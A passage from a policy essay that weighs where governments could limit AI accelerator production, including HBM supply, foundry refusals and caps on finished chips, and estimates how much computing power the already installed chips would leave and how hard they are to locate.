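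A second test could catch both, for example by covering any chip with a processing performance above 5,000, with or without HBM. However, engineers and film studios use the RTX Pro 6000 graphics card for ordinary work, and Nvidia's fastest gaming cards are closely related to it. The clean separation between AI chips and consumer chips depends on AI designers continuing to use HBM.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chip designs will change. A treaty could speed up the change. Nobody now leaves HBM out of a chip to avoid looking like an AI designer, but if using a large amount of HBM led to inspections and a production cap, companies would have a reason to build more chips like the 950PR. HBM would therefore be a less reliable sign of an AI chip in the fifth year of a treaty than in the first.

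Ordinary devices could also become powerful enough, collectively, to train leading AI models. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander relays Plan A's estimate that training one such model on consumer hardware would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. No government could organize that secretly today. But Alexander expects production of consumer hardware to double by the mid-2030s at present growth rates. If production were heading for that level, governments under Plan A would limit it with tradable permits or require makers to redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI. Restrictions that begin with specialized chips may therefore eventually extend to phones and laptops.

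### Five places to apply a limit

Governments could intervene at five points between the machines that print circuits and the sale of a finished accelerator. One is the foundry, where TSMC would keep making processors for phones and PCs but refuse to make AI accelerators. *If Anyone Builds It* describes much the same arrangement, in which inspectors check that factories make only chips that aren't specialized for AI.

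The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. They assume a complete stop at each point.

| Where governments intervene | Harm to other users | Delay before AI chip sales stop | Ease of checking | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of new lithography machines | High | Many years | Easy | Slow, because nobody built machines in the meantime |
| Advanced factory capacity | Very high | 2 to 5 months | Easy | Months if factories stand idle, years if governments dismantle them |
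| Foundry's refusal of AI designs | Low | 2 to 5 months | Moderate | About 5 months |
| HBM or CoWoS supply | Low for a deep cut in HBM, somewhat higher for CoWoS | About 2 months, plus any stocks | Easy for HBM, harder for CoWoS | Months |
| Sales of finished AI chips | Lowest | None | Easy at the packaging plant, hard after sale | Immediate |

The delays come mostly from Epoch AI's production schedule, which puts the finished logic wafer ten weeks before the accelerator's sale and the HBM eight weeks before. If a wafer also spends 13 weeks in the factory (an assumption), a foundry that only stopped starting new wafers would keep supplying accelerators for 23 weeks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 440,000 a week. After the government acted, Nvidia could therefore still sell:

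- If the government stopped HBM deliveries: 8 weeks' output, or 3.5 million H100-equivalents
- If TSMC stopped all AI wafers, including unfinished ones: 10 weeks' output, or 4.4 million
- If TSMC only stopped starting new AI wafers: 23 weeks' output, or 10 million

These differences matter in an emergency, but hardly at all in a restriction meant to last ten years.

A ban on new lithography machines would restrain AI far more slowly, and AI companies could expand in the meantime by taking other buyers' wafers. If the ban began when AI used 28 percent of advanced wafers, the low estimate for late 2026, accelerator designers could increase their supply up to 3.6-fold (1 ÷ 0.28) by taking the rest. The ban would be easy to verify because the most advanced machines are as big as a school bus and weigh 200 tons. It would take effect sooner if ASML also stopped supplying spare parts and service,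 but the factories that make phone processors need those too.

Inspectors would need access to confidential chip designs to check a foundry's refusal. HBM makes this easier because a processor that uses it needs rows of connections for it along the edges of the die, which an inspector could find in the design before TSMC made any wafers. Accelerators that use phone or graphics memory would be harder to identify because ordinary processors have the same kinds of connections.

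Whether a limit should be easy to reverse depends on its purpose. Governments that aren't sure AI is dangerous enough to justify a halt would want a limit they could undo cheaply. A limit on HBM would suit them fairly well, because memory makers could switch their lines to conventional memory, keep the idle HBM tools and switch back later.

The same flexibility would worry governments that feared breakout. A country that left the agreement could restart its HBM lines and have new accelerators within perhaps half a year. Scher and colleagues think breakout might take a decade or more if the world had decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that produces them. They still chose to keep both, under monitoring, and accept a shorter warning time because they want people to be able to use existing AI models.

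### Why not limit the chips themselves?

If governments can identify AI chips, they could cap the number sold and leave memory and packaging alone. This objection to an HBM limit is hard to answer when it comes to harm to other buyers. Suppose a government wants to halve the production of AI computing. A cap on accelerators would take no HBM from laboratories, router makers and other small buyers, but halving the HBM supply would take between 5 and 10 of every 100 units from them, unless the government reserved some for them.

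The cap would also free the same memory wafers. If Nvidia could sell only half as many accelerators, it would buy about half as much HBM, and memory makers could use the spare wafers for phone and PC memory.

A cap on finished chips would also be more predictable. Designers who lost half their HBM could put less on each accelerator or leave it off the ones that only process prompts, so computing power might fall by much less than half. Those changes would not help them get around a cap on total processing performance. The government would have to cap performance rather than the number of chips, though, because a cap on the number would encourage designers to make bigger ones.

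Restricting AI chips directly is difficult because they are hard to define. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits, and it could design more chips just below any new threshold. A limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would miss some accelerators, but it would be harder to evade because manufacturers couldn't redesign HBM into another kind of memory without losing bandwidth.

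HBM is most useful as a check on a chip cap. Memory makers would report how many stacks they shipped, packaging plants would report how many accelerators they finished, and inspectors would compare the two. If each of the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 had eight stacks:

- Stacks shipped: 5.9 million × 8 = 47 million
- A 1 percent discrepancy: 470,000 stacks, enough for 59,000 accelerators
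- Their computing power: 59,000 × 3.9 = 230,000 H100-equivalents

The American exception for slower HBM lets sellers ignore a discrepancy of up to 1 percent. A treaty like MIRI's would require owners to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, so it would need much stricter accounting that includes even the packages broken in assembly.

An HBM limit is also poorly suited to MIRI's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop large training runs while letting people use existing models, but scarce HBM slows the use of those models much more than it slows pretraining, though it would also slow reinforcement learning.

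The same problem affects their suggestion that inspectors might limit the arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth of chips already in use to tell permitted use from forbidden training. Limiting arithmetic speed would work better than limiting bandwidth. Slow network links between chips, which they also suggest, would work better too, because training at 2025 levels of technology needs chips to exchange far more data than running a model does.

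This mismatch matters less to a government that wants less AI computing of every kind. Such a government could cap finished chips, use HBM counts to catch cheating, and keep a limit on HBM in reserve in case designers found too many ways around the cap. Some of the controls on buyers already exist. Alexander points out that the American rules of January 2026 for selling chips to China require sellers to check their customers.

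### The accelerators already installed

Stopping production at any of these points would leave every existing accelerator running. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That figure counts old and new chips equally, so it doesn't measure total computing power.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 0.9 million, so a production halt at the end of that year would leave at least 24 million in existence. That excludes the year's output from Google, Amazon and AMD, and everything made before 2026. Some of the new chips may not be installed by then for lack of a data center with enough power, but the halt wouldn't stop their owners from installing them later.

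Those chips could train very large models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take 7.3 days to do 10²² operations. That is about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100. If companies linked a tenth of the 24 million, they could do 2.4 × 10²¹ operations per second:

| Training run | Operations | Time on 2.4 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
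| MIRI's proposed limit | 10²⁴ | 7 minutes |
| GPT-4, by Belfield's figure | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 hours |
| A thousand times GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 months |

Nobody today could run millions of chips together this efficiently, and the chips belong to many different companies. But even at a tenth of the speed, training a model with a hundred times GPT-4's training compute would take about three months. A production halt alone would therefore not stop companies from training much larger models.

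*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if dangerous AI is coming soon, it is already too late for policies on chip production. The author later conceded that readers had made a good case for export controls. The size of the stock of chips already installed supports the original argument if "soon" means within a year.

Over a longer period, a halt would remove a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia implies that Nvidia will make about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If its output grows at a steady rate from 23 million in 2026, it will make about 48 million in 2027. A halt at the end of 2026 would then prevent 148 million in two years. If chips from before 2026 add another 20 million to the stock, which is a rough guess, the comparison at the end of 2028 is:

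- With a halt: 24 + 20 = 44 million H100-equivalents
- Without a halt: 44 + 148 = 192 million

The world would have about 23 percent of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had. This estimate counts only Nvidia's new chips, so the true figure would probably be lower.

After a worldwide halt, the remaining chips would stay useful for longer than they do now, because no new generation would replace them. Belfield argues that countries can't stockpile AI chips effectively, since new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months, but that applies when one country loses access and its rivals don't. Companies would also have a strong reason to repair the chips they had. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59 percent would still be working after five years.

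Better training methods could more than make up for the failures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the surviving chips would be worth far more in five years than the whole stock is today:

0.59 × 3⁵ ≈ 143 times as much training

This is why MIRI's draft would also restrict research on AI methods. Those methods might not keep improving threefold a year, since much of the research depends on experiments with ever more chips. But even at 1.5-fold a year, the surviving chips could do the equivalent of 4.5 times as much training as the original stock.

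Governments would therefore have to find the existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are. Epoch AI's list of large data centers, compiled from public sources, covers only 15 percent of the chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centers with more than about 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings.

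Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records and send in inspectors. Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips, and Plan A calculates that a secret project with that many would need more than a decade to develop AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage.

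That may be reassuring while the other side has millions of chips, but it would be less so after the kind of dismantling Krueger proposes, because 300,000 hidden chips could then be the largest collection in the world. MIRI's draft would leave the declared chips intact and give governments 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored data center.
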